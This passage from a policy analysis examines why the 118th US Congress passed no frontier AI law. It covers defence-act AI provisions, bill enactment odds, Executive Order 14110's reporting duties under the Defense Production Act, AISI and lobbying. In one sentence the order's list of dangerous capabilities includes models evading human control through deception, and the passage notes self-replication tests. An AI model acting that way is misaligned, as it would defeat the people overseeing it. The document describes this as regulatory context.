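The two bills that passed the Senate were the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, and the Take It Down Act, which would have made publishing such images a crime. Both passed by unanimous consent and died in the House.

The number of laws also depends on how they are counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) changed its method and found 25 American AI laws from 2016 to 2025, whereas the previous edition had found 27 from 2016 to 2024. By either count, the United States had passed more AI laws than any other country in the comparison, but the number of laws is a poor measure of how strictly a country regulates AI.

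### What became law?

Congress enacted most of its AI provisions in the two yearly defence acts. Stanford HAI counts each defence act as one law, however many AI provisions it contains, so its count of five understates how much AI legislation Congress enacted. But nearly all of that legislation was about what the government should do with AI.

President Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024 on 22 December 2023. *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (Lenhart 2024) describes three of the act's AI sections. Lenhart, a former congressional staff member, ran IDDP's tracker.

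- Section 1521 set up a council of senior defence officials to oversee the department's use of data and AI, including its guidance on ethics and on reducing unintended bias.
- Section 1543 created a prize competition for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content.
- Section 1544 required the Defense Department to assess whether the AI it uses complies with a framework for testing and evaluation.

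A fourth provision, section 1542, came closest to addressing frontier models. It required the department to develop a "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws, for the foundation models it was integrating into its operations.

The act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed on 23 December 2024, included the AI security centre at the National Security Agency. It also required the Defense Department to set up a working group on AI with allied countries, much like one two House members had proposed in a separate bill, the Five AIs Act. Another provision stated that AI should not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons, the aim of the bills Markey and Lieu had led.

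None of these provisions imposed duties on private companies simply for developing AI. A company might have to show that its model passed the Defense Department's tests before selling it to the department, but it could avoid the tests by not making the sale. A company that trained a model with 10²⁶ operations and offered it to the public had no new duty under either act. Lenhart thought the testing provisions could still push the industry to develop standards for assessing risk, because the government buys so much and later laws could refer to the same standards. That is plausible in the long run, though a standard for military software might not cover the risks that worry people about public chatbots.

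The first of these acts could have included a stronger measure. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, which would have required American investors to notify the government about certain investments in Chinese technology, including AI. It dealt with investors rather than developers, but it would have placed a duty on private companies. The bill was certain to pass, but negotiators dropped the measure from the final text despite the Senate vote.

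Congress could also have provided money. Lenhart argued at the start of 2024 that nearly every bill on her list depended on NIST to write standards, so what Congress appropriated that year would matter more than what it authorized. In March 2024 Congress agreed to give NIST up to $10 million to set up AISI, but the same deal cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth. By Lenhart's standard, Congress was barely funding the groundwork that later regulation would need.

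### The House task force

The House had no equivalent of Schumer's working group until February 2024, when Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up a Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. It had 12 members from each party, with Jay Obernolte as chair and Ted Lieu as co-chair. Its report, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, came out on 17 December 2024, ten days after the final text of the defence act. That was too late to influence the 118th Congress, and the members meant it as a guide for the next one.

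The report has chapters on subjects including farming, health care, copyright and the energy use of data centres, but none on catastrophic risk or losing control of AI systems. The members recommended that Congress proceed in small steps and leave most regulation to the agencies that already oversee each industry. IBM's Christina Montgomery had asked for something similar at the first Judiciary hearing. Both proposals have the same weakness for frontier AI, because no existing agency oversees the training of general-purpose models.

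The task force addressed some of the dangers that concerned Romney's group. It wanted the government to evaluate whether AI makes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats worse. It found limited evidence for restricting models whose weights anyone can download, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. It did not propose a licence, a compute threshold or a compulsory test before release.

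Like the four senators in May, the 24 House members, who came from both parties, agreed on a long document but not on any duty for frontier developers. The House report is slightly better evidence of what could pass, because the group came from a chamber with a Republican majority and included members with very different views. The report also suggests that Romney's bill, introduced two days later, was well outside what the House was ready to consider.

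### How often does any bill become law?

Members of Congress introduce far more bills than Congress could pass. They introduce some to please a group of voters or to start a discussion that may take ten years. The figures below are rounded and exclude resolutions, which seldom become law.

| Congress | Bills introduced | Public laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2019) | About 11,000 | 442 | 4% |
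| 116th (2019–2021) | About 14,000 | 344 | 2.5% |
| 117th (2021–2023) | About 15,000 | 362 | 2.4% |
| 118th (2023–2025) | About 16,000 | 274 | 1.7% |

The 118th Congress enacted fewer laws than any other in at least fifty years, and AI bills as a group became law at roughly the same low rate as other bills. Congress enacted 1.7% of bills overall. At that rate, between six and seven of the 392 AI bills counted by Stanford HAI would have become law, and about five did.

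Now take frontier AI alone. Suppose there were 20 such bills, which is twice as many as the main bills and lighter measures discussed above, and suppose each had a 2% chance of becoming law. If the bills' fates were independent, the chance that none passed would be 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Even with 20 bills, the chance that Congress would enact none is about two in three. With ten bills, it rises to 82%. On these numbers, enacting no bills is the normal result and doesn't require an explanation specific to AI.

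The bills' fates were not independent, though. They competed for the same few days of floor time, went to many of the same committees and depended on the same year-end negotiations. Suppose AI bills could pass only if leaders agreed to attach an AI package to some larger bill, that such a deal had a 10% chance, and that each bill then had a 20% chance of getting into the package. Each bill's overall chance is still 2%, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But the chance that none passes is now:

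0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.90

Correlation of this kind makes a total failure more likely, because the bills mostly fail together, but it also makes that failure weaker evidence of how keen Congress was to regulate. In a much keener Congress, each bill might have a 10% chance of passing. If the bills were independent, all 20 would fail only 12% of the time, so zero laws would be about five and a half times as likely in the ordinary Congress as in the keen one. That would be decent evidence that Congress wasn't keen. But if the keen Congress also depended on a package deal, with a 50% chance of a deal and the same 20% chance for each bill if there was one, all 20 would fail about 51% of the time. Zero laws would then be less than twice as likely in the ordinary Congress (90% against 51%), so the two would be hard to tell apart.

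The second model looks more like December 2024, when the talks over AI measures all failed together. The probabilities are invented, and the real ones could be quite different.

A good objection to using the average rate is that it covers thousands of bills that nobody seriously tried to pass, along with many easy ones, such as those naming post offices. The bill to authorize AISI had committee approval in both chambers and wide support from industry, so its chance was surely well above 2%. Its failure is therefore more informative than that of H.R. 6881, which no Republican sponsored. The average rate is a reason not to read much into the number zero, but it can't explain why one of the strongest bills failed.

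States enacted a much larger share of their AI bills than Congress did. Stanford HAI counted 150 AI bills in state legislatures in 2023, of which 38 became law, or about 25%. But states generally enact a larger share of their bills on any subject, and in most states that year one party held the governorship and both chambers. The gap reflects the difficulty of passing any federal law more than a special reluctance about AI.

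### Was it the institutions?

Several things made it hard to pass any law in 2023 and 2024, but some explain what happened to frontier AI bills better than others.

Divided government is probably the main reason Congress passed so few laws overall, since each party could block the other. The 117th Congress, in which Democrats controlled both chambers, did pass laws that were mainly about AI. Stanford HAI mentions the AI Training Act of 2022, which required training for government employees, and Lenhart mentions the Advancing American AI Act, on how agencies assess the AI they use. In the 118th, similar bills on the government's own use of AI stalled. Those bills put no burden on frontier developers, so something more general than a dispute over those companies must have been holding AI bills back.

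No senator filibustered a frontier AI bill, because no such bill reached the Senate floor. The threat of a filibuster mattered earlier, when Senate leaders decided which bills were worth several days of floor time. But it can't explain why House bills with broad support in committee never got a House vote.

AI affects many policy areas, so AI bills were referred to many committees. The 17 House bills in the TRP memo went to eight committees. The Five AIs Act alone went to three of them, and a bill on labelling AI content went to two. IDDP's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) noted that the new bills seemed to recognize both near-term harms and existential risks, but called them a "scattered approach". Having so many committees involved made a comprehensive law much harder to pass. This was less of a problem for narrower bills. The Senate Commerce Committee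 handled both S. 4178 and S. 3312, and approved them on the same day.

The House removed Speaker Kevin McCarthy on 3 October 2023 and could pass nothing until it elected Johnson on 25 October. Those three weeks are a poor explanation for the failure of frontier AI bills, because members had not yet introduced any of the five main ones. But the speakership crisis had longer effects. Congress finished its fiscal 2024 spending bills almost six months late, which took up time in early 2024, and a new Speaker with a tiny majority had good reason to avoid anything that divided his party.

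**The election year** fits the dates much better, because many of the bills were ready only when little time was left to pass them. The House Science Committee approved AI bills on 11 September 2024 and again on 25 September, the day the House left Washington until after the election. Supporters then had only the few weeks after the election to pass them. Congress had spent much of the earlier time learning about AI. Stanford HAI counted 131 witnesses at hearings on AI in 2023, up from 18 the year before. Lawmakers who have just begun to study a subject may reasonably want to wait before regulating it.

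### Bills that had majorities and still failed

Congress also didn't pass two popular technology bills, one on children's safety online and the other on general data privacy. This suggests that legislators' attitude to frontier AI wasn't the whole problem.

The Kids Online Safety Act would have required social media platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. It had more than 60 Senate cosponsors. On 30 July 2024, the day before the Commerce Committee approved the AISI bill, the Senate passed it as part of a larger children's package by 91 votes to 3. A House committee approved a revised version in September, but Johnson, who had concerns about free speech, never brought it to the floor. The bill expired when that Congress ended. By December 2025, Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and the House was still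 at the subcommittee stage. That month, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some of them about AI chatbots.

Privacy bills have an even longer record of nearly passing. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the House never voted on it. Lenhart explains why the bill faced trouble in the next Congress. The committee had more turnover than any other in the House, and its new members had to learn the compromises behind a 144-page text. Generative AI raised further questions, such as whether companies could train models on sensitive information that was already public. More states also passed privacy laws, which made it harder to agree on which ones a national standard should override.

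In April 2024 that committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and Cantwell, her Democratic counterpart in the Senate, published a new draft, the American Privacy Rights Act. The chairs of the two most important committees had agreed across party lines, which had not happened with any frontier AI bill. House Republican leaders opposed the draft, and in June the House committee cancelled its markup shortly before it was due to start.

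Lenhart also thinks AI hurt these older bills. Advocates argued in 2023 that the privacy and competition bills would give regulators tools against some of the harms of generative AI, but she says lawmakers were drawn to AI's novelty and "started from scratch" instead. She had worked on technology policy in the House and was clearly attached to the earlier proposals. Still, if she is right, the attention Congress gave AI delayed some of the laws that could have covered parts of it.

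These cases show that a technology bill could have overwhelming support in a committee, or even in a whole chamber, and still fail because a few leaders didn't want a vote. They also put many legislators on record as willing to bind technology companies, since 91 senators voted for the children's bill and 53 committee members voted for the privacy bill. Frontier AI differs because there was no similar vote on a law to make developers test their models or get permission to release them.

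Congress could also act fast when its leaders wanted to. On 13 March 2024, the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill, introduced eight days earlier, to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned from American app stores. Leaders attached a revised version to a foreign aid package, and Biden signed it on 24 April, 50 days after the bill was introduced. The bill faced the same divided government and filibuster in the same election year. Supporters had presented it as protection against China, and House leaders had made it a priority. The Take It Down Act took longer. It died in the House, but its sponsors reintroduced it, and it became law in May 2025. It requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a report.

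## What did Executive Order 14110 do, and on what authority?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies training models above a compute threshold to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. It did not require them to get a licence, pass a test or delay a release. Biden based the reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets presidents collect information about industry for national defence. Critics argued that the act didn't authorise these requirements, and no court had ruled on the question when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

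### What did developers have to report?

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register. Most of it directs federal agencies on subjects such as civil rights, workers and the government's own use of AI. The reporting duties for frontier developers take up less than a page.

Those duties concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and worked in many different contexts. They also had to perform very well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Anderljung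 and colleagues had used similar examples in July. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to stop users from reaching a dangerous capability.

A company developing such a model, or showing that it intended to, had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, including how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft
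- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer

NIST was supposed to write guidance for the tests within 270 days. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication, and the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events". Altman had suggested to the Senate in May that models should have to pass a self-replication test before release. The order only required companies to report the result, and until NIST wrote its guidance, a company that had run no such test had nothing to report.

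Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training a model on it.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models that could help with cyberattacks. This part of the order relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents extra powers during a declared national emergency. Romney and his fellow sponsors later included similar checks on foreign cloud customers in their bill.

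### A training run against the threshold

The order left the Commerce Department to decide which models and clusters companies had to report, and to update the conditions regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections between them, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

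Suppose a company plans a language model with 600 billion parameters and wants to train it on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and token, as long as the model uses all its parameters on every token. The planned run would therefore take:

6 × (6 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations

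That is 72% of the threshold, so the company would not have to report the model. If the company used 30 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations and it would have to report. The larger run would take 12.5 days on a cluster that just met the cluster threshold, if the chips ran at their full theoretical speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, it would take about a month.

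The answer also depends on what counts as one operation. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step. If the company counted each step as one operation, the larger run would come to 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations and fall below the threshold. The Commerce Department later proposed counting each step as two operations, as in the rule of thumb.

The order treated biological models as a special case of dual-use foundation models, with their own threshold, but they didn't really fit its definition of that category. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences hasn't learned from broad data, and it might have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The order probably included such models because a fairly small one could help someone design a pathogen.

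### From a survey to a proposed rule

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. BIS is better known for export controls, but it also surveys industries that matter to the military.

The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which one survey couldn't provide. *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024), from the law firm Winston & Strawn, explains that under the existing regulations nobody had to respond until BIS issued a survey. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made reporting automatic (Federal Register, 2024).

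The company with the 1.08 × 10²⁶ run would have gone through these steps if it planned to start training in September.

1. By 15 April, it emails BIS to say that it plans a run above the threshold. The notice has to cover everything it plans to do up to 15 October.
2. BIS sends questions about the training, the weights, the safety tests and anything else relevant to the model's safety or to national security.
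3. The company answers within 30 days. It has 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions.
4. It sends another notice every quarter while it has activities to report. After that, it has to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it has nothing new.

BIS could not have postponed the run at any of these steps. If the company reported that its model gave real help to someone making a biological weapon, it could still have released the model the next day. The government could have tried to persuade the company to wait or looked for another law to use. The public would probably not have found out, because the DPA requires the government to keep such reports confidential in most cases. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework and H.R. 6881 would have required developers to publish information about their models.

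BIS also changed the definition of a cluster, dropping the condition that the machines be in a single data centre but raising the required connection speed between them from more than 100 gigabits a second to more than 300. Biological models would have gone into a separate survey.

The rule would have affected very few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said that the threshold for models was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use". The range is oddly wide given that BIS had surveyed the industry in January, though it may have been protecting confidential answers. BIS expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

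Comments were due by 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order three months after that deadline, and there is no sign that it has issued one since. Companies' only known reporting under the order was their response to the survey.

### The founding of AISI

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. She was in London for the first international summit on AI safety, and Britain was setting up its own institute.

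The Commerce Department put AISI inside NIST. The order's section on standards doesn't mention an institute, but it required NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming dual-use foundation models, and AISI took on much of that work. In July 2024 the institute published draft guidance for developers on managing the risk of people misusing their models.

AISI could not force a company to hand over a model, so it could test models only if the companies agreed. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company. BIS could demand answers from companies but had to rely on what they told it. Romney's bill would have given a single office the power to require a test, check the results and act on them.

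Creating AISI this way was easy because a department can reorganize its own staff without asking Congress. But it left the institute without the statutory basis that S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 were meant to provide.

### The power to ask

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that the government could get what it needed from private industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles still in use. Title I lets the president make companies fill government orders first. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including the power Biden used to collect information.

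That power is very broad. The president can get reports from any person, inspect their records and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The information only has to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the act. Congress specified that the power covers gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS.

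The power to punish a company that refuses is much weaker. The act allows up to a year in prison, but the maximum fine is $10,000, about one ten-thousandth of what Anderljung and colleagues thought a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost. Most large companies would comply anyway, because they don't want to commit a crime or fall out with the government, but the fine would hardly deter a determined company.

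In its proposed rule, BIS argued that the government needed information about AI models for national defence. Makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, it said, and would need the most advanced models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many companies were building such models. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Foreign adversaries or terrorists might also use the models to develop weapons, so the government needed to know what the models could do.

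Most of this is a conventional argument about military supply. The last part instead concerns the danger a model poses to the public, and it mattered most for frontier AI safety.

### Does the DPA reach this far?

In March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee held a hearing on "White House Overreach on AI", where one of the complaints was the use of the Defense Production Act. Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) sets out the legal argument in detail. Mehra was a Yale law student writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

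Mehra concedes that the power to collect information is written in "broad language" and that Biden could plausibly have relied on it. But the information has to help the president administer the DPA, and in her view the act is meant to ensure that critical goods are available for national defence. Presidents used it during the Cold War to get minerals and weapons produced, and during the COVID-19 pandemic to get vaccines and ventilators. AI was not in short supply, and she thinks Biden wanted the reports mainly to prepare for later regulation, which has nothing to do with production.

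The point about shortages is weak. Title I of the Defense Production Act requires the president to find that a material is scarce before controlling its distribution in the civilian market, but the act's provision on collecting information has no such condition. Such a condition would make little sense there, since the government often needs to study an industry to find out whether a shortage is coming.

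Her history also leaves out the most relevant practice, which is BIS's regular surveys of industrial sectors under the DPA. BIS asks companies about their suppliers, finances, research and production capacity. A survey of AI developers is much closer to that practice than to the orders to make ventilators. The new elements were the request for safety test results and the requirement that companies report every quarter without waiting for a survey.

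Mehra also argues that the order's real concerns were problems like discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which have no clear link to national defence. But she takes most of her examples from the order's opening sections, which set out Biden's general policy on AI. The reporting section's stated purpose is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defence and protecting critical infrastructure. It names tests for risks like biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, but none for bias.

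Congress has also expanded the DPA's definition of national defence well beyond weapons, adding energy in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure protection in 2003. The act's definition of critical infrastructure includes computer systems. A model that could help someone attack the power grid falls fairly easily within these definitions.

Presidents of both parties have also used the act freely. Mehra lists Trump's order on meat-processing plants and Biden's help for makers of baby formula, although she thinks both went too far. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the act as a general-purpose tool that both parties use to subsidize favoured industries. These examples make Biden's use of it for AI look less unusual, but they don't settle whether it was lawful, since a president can't gain a power just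 by using it often.

Mehra's other argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. She suggests that courts might treat the costs of compliance as a sign of a major question. They might also consider the hundreds of AI bills that state legislatures took up in 2024, which she reads as a sign that Congress had yet to fully address the issue. The doctrine would be a serious problem for a licensing scheme built on the DPA, but it seems much less of a problem for a duty to answer questions, which would take 15 rich companies about 5,000 hours a year.

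Mehra also weakens her case by what she would allow. She thinks a president could use the DPA to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. She also expects courts to accept an order from Trump requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if its purpose was to protect against foreign adversaries. Making a company train its model in a particular way burdens it much more than making it report test results. She seems to disagree with Biden largely about how he justified the order, and his lawyers could have fixed much of that by rewriting it.

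She is more convincing about where such reporting might lead. In its proposed rule, BIS says the order required companies to supply "other information" about the safety of their models and about risks to national security. The order's list contains no such item and ends with the test results. This catch-all would have let BIS ask about almost anything, and the further its questions moved from military supply, the harder they would have been to defend in court.

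The basic duty to report was probably lawful. The words of the statute cover it, and the most important questions had a reasonable connection to defence. But while the DPA let Biden collect information "in his discretion", it didn't let him forbid a company to train or release a model. He would have needed a new law for that, and nobody in Congress had introduced one when he signed the order.

### Renewing the act

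Another weakness of the DPA as a basis for regulation is that most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, sometimes for five years and sometimes for only a few months.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) says that Congress revived it in November and extended it to 30 January 2026. The report also lists the four sections of the act that never expire, which don't include the power to collect information. If Biden's order had still been in force that autumn, the Commerce Department would probably have had to stop demanding new reports for several weeks because of a lapse unrelated to AI. The updated *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records that the yearly defence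 act extended the DPA again in December 2025, to 30 September 2026.

House members tried to replace these short extensions with a full rewrite. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688) would renew the DPA until September 2031. It would let the government put its own orders first only in declared emergencies, and would set up a subcommittee of officials to study how emerging technologies, including AI, affect national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 on 15 April 2026. By mid-August, no senator had introduced a Senate version.

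The bill would leave the power that Biden used largely intact. It would bar presidents from using the power to collect sensitive personal information, but that would hardly affect questions about training runs. The maximum fine for refusing to answer would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. So a committee with a Republican majority voted unanimously to keep the legal basis of Biden's reporting rules and make it somewhat stronger. The vote doesn't show that its members approved of those rules, since the bill is mostly about minerals, medical supplies and the management of the DPA's money, and they may not have considered AI reporting at all. But if they had thought Biden's use of the power set a dangerous precedent, this bill was a good opportunity to rule it out.

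In June, much of the same language appeared among the texts submitted to the House Rules Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), apparently as an amendment to the next defence bill. That bill was still unfinished at the end of October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), so supporters of the rewrite had at least one more chance that year.

It's less clear what happened to the DPA itself after 30 September 2026. On 2 September Trump signed a stopgap law that extended various expiring programmes until 11 December. National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) describes the law's effect on chemical regulation. In late October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that DPA money was going to a natural gas pipeline. This suggests the government was still using the act,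 but it doesn't show that Congress had renewed the power to collect information.

### What could only a statute do?

The order shows some of the limits on what Biden could do. He told the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether AI models could help with nuclear or biological threats, but only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". He gave orders to ordinary departments, but only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies to consider acting.

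Congress faced none of these limits, as long as it stayed within the Constitution. The table compares what Biden could do by order with what Congress could have done by passing a law.

| Measure | By executive order | By statute |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers | Possible under the DPA, with small fines and only while the DPA is in force | Could require reports permanently, with penalties large enough to deter a frontier developer |
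| Licences | No general power to require a licence to train or release a model in the United States, though export-control law can cover transfers abroad | Could ban unlicensed training or release |
| A new agency | Could set up a body like AISI inside a department, using powers the department already had | Could create an independent regulator with its own powers to inspect, fine and block releases |
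| Appropriations | No new money | Could fund a regulator for as long as Congress chose |
| Liability | No new right for victims to sue, and no change to Section 230 | Could do both |
| Preemption (overriding state laws) | Not by the order alone, though agencies can sometimes override state law with rules that Congress has authorized | Could set one national standard, or let states go further |
| Permanence | Any later president can revoke it in a day | Lasts until Congress repeals it, unless it has an expiry date like the DPA's |

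## Who supported frontier AI legislation, and who opposed it?

Eighteen members of the 118th Congress, about 3% of the total, sponsored or cosponsored one of the three main bills that would have imposed a duty on companies developing frontier models. Safety organizations wanted such duties, while some investors and developers of open models opposed them. The largest AI companies supported regulation in public but took a different position in private meetings. Most Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI, but there is little evidence that this affected how they voted before 2026.

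### Eighteen sponsors

The three bills were Thune and Klobuchar's S. 3312, Beyer's disclosure bill, H.R. 6881, and S. 5616, from Romney's group. S. 3312 is a borderline case because its main duties fell on businesses that use AI. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) lists the bill's eight sponsors, four from each party. The table counts sponsors and cosponsors together.

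| Bills counted | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three | 11 | 6 | 1 | 18 |
| Only those with duties mainly on model developers (H.R. 6881 and S. 5616) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Only the one with a required safety test and a government veto (S. 5616) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

No member of Congress sponsored or cosponsored more than one of the bills. House members can't cosponsor a Senate bill, so only the two Senate bills could have shared a sponsor, and senators had only two weeks to join Romney's before the Congress ended. But his group had gained only one member, Hassan, in the eight months it took to turn its framework into a bill. Adding Blumenthal and Hawley, who published a licensing framework but no licensing bill, would bring the total to 20 members.

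These numbers are small but not unusual for AI bills. *AI Legislation Tracker*, from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, lists the cosponsor count for each AI bill up to May 2024. Of the first 18 bills listed, most of which would promote AI or regulate the government's own use of it, ten had one cosponsor or none. Lieu's proposal for a commission had nine cosponsors.

The CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to shared computing and data, did much better than the other bills on that list, with 49 cosponsors. Its sponsor was Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. Her colleagues were much less willing to support the disclosure bill she introduced with Beyer, which would have required companies to publish information about their models. It had four cosponsors after a full year.

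Cosponsor counts also depend on how hard a sponsor tries to recruit cosponsors. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) compares some of the most active sponsors in the House. Democrat Eleanor Holmes Norton introduced most of her bills alone or with a few colleagues, while fellow Democrat Joe Neguse sometimes gathered a large group. Beyer may not have sought many cosponsors for a bill he introduced three days before Christmas.

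### How many organizations lobbied on AI?

US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and the subjects they work on, but not which side they take. Companies report only their total lobbying spending, so outsiders can't tell how much went to AI. The disclosures are therefore a good measure of interest but a poor one of opposition.

The table shows how many organizations lobbied the federal government on AI from 2022 to 2025, as counted by OpenSecrets, a watchdog that tracks money in politics. The counts for 2022 and 2023 come from Henshall (2024), *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, and the 2024 count comes from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025). The 2025 count comes from *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, Truthout's reprint of OpenSecrets' own analysis. The table also shows the number of individual lobbyists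 who worked on AI, taken from *Generative Influence* by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that favors stricter regulation.

| Year | Organizations lobbying on AI | Individual lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 451 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 648 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 774 | 3,570 | 26% |

ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* also cites OpenSecrets but gives a lower count for 2024, 462 organizations, almost the same as the year before. That article came out before the year's lobbying reports were complete, and the figure of 648 fits OpenSecrets' later statement that the number of clients grew 44% from 2023 to 2024.

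An earlier Public Citizen study, *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, used a wider definition that included subjects like self-driving cars and facial recognition. It counted 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023, and found that 85% of the lobbyists hired in 2023 worked for corporations or for trade groups aligned with them.

Most of those corporations weren't AI companies, though. The technology industry accounted for only a fifth of the lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most (81), followed by the tax software company Intuit (64) and Microsoft (60). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top ten. These totals include car makers lobbying on self-driving vehicles as well as companies trying to stop a licensing law, so they overstate how much lobbying concerned frontier models.

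The executive order also attracted lobbyists. The number who reported lobbying the White House on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the last quarter, when Biden signed the order. But Congress remained the main target. Over the whole year, 97% of the lobbyists in Public Citizen's data lobbied the Senate, and about a third lobbied the White House.

ABC News reports that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign a success because no bill to regulate AI had advanced. The industry may well have discouraged some sponsors. But Congress passes so few bills that most would have failed even if no one had lobbied against them. The bill to authorize AISI, which the leading developers supported, also failed, along with the bills that would have imposed duties on them.

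### What did the companies want?

The leading companies voiced support for legislation in public. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* records that Microsoft pushed for a new federal agency and for licences to operate the most powerful models, much as Altman had at the Senate hearing.

Henshall found that many companies were cooperative about regulation in public but tended to favor permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. The public statements may still have been sincere, since a company can want a federal regulator and oppose the details of every bill that would create one. But a senator who had heard Altman call for licensing could easily have overestimated how much OpenAI would help a bill requiring it.

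A California bill tested support for frontier AI legislation better than anything in Washington did. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, have auditors check them, and keep the ability to shut a model down. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic, after winning changes to the text, told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

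OpenAI's objection was reasonable in itself, since a national standard would avoid conflicting state rules. But when OpenAI raised it in August 2024, no bill in Congress would have set such a standard for frontier models, so in practice the company was arguing for no binding rules in the meantime. Eight California Democrats in the US House, including Eshoo, had also asked Newsom to veto the California bill if it passed. She supported federal disclosure rules but opposed the state bill, which imposed stronger duties.

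### Investors and open models

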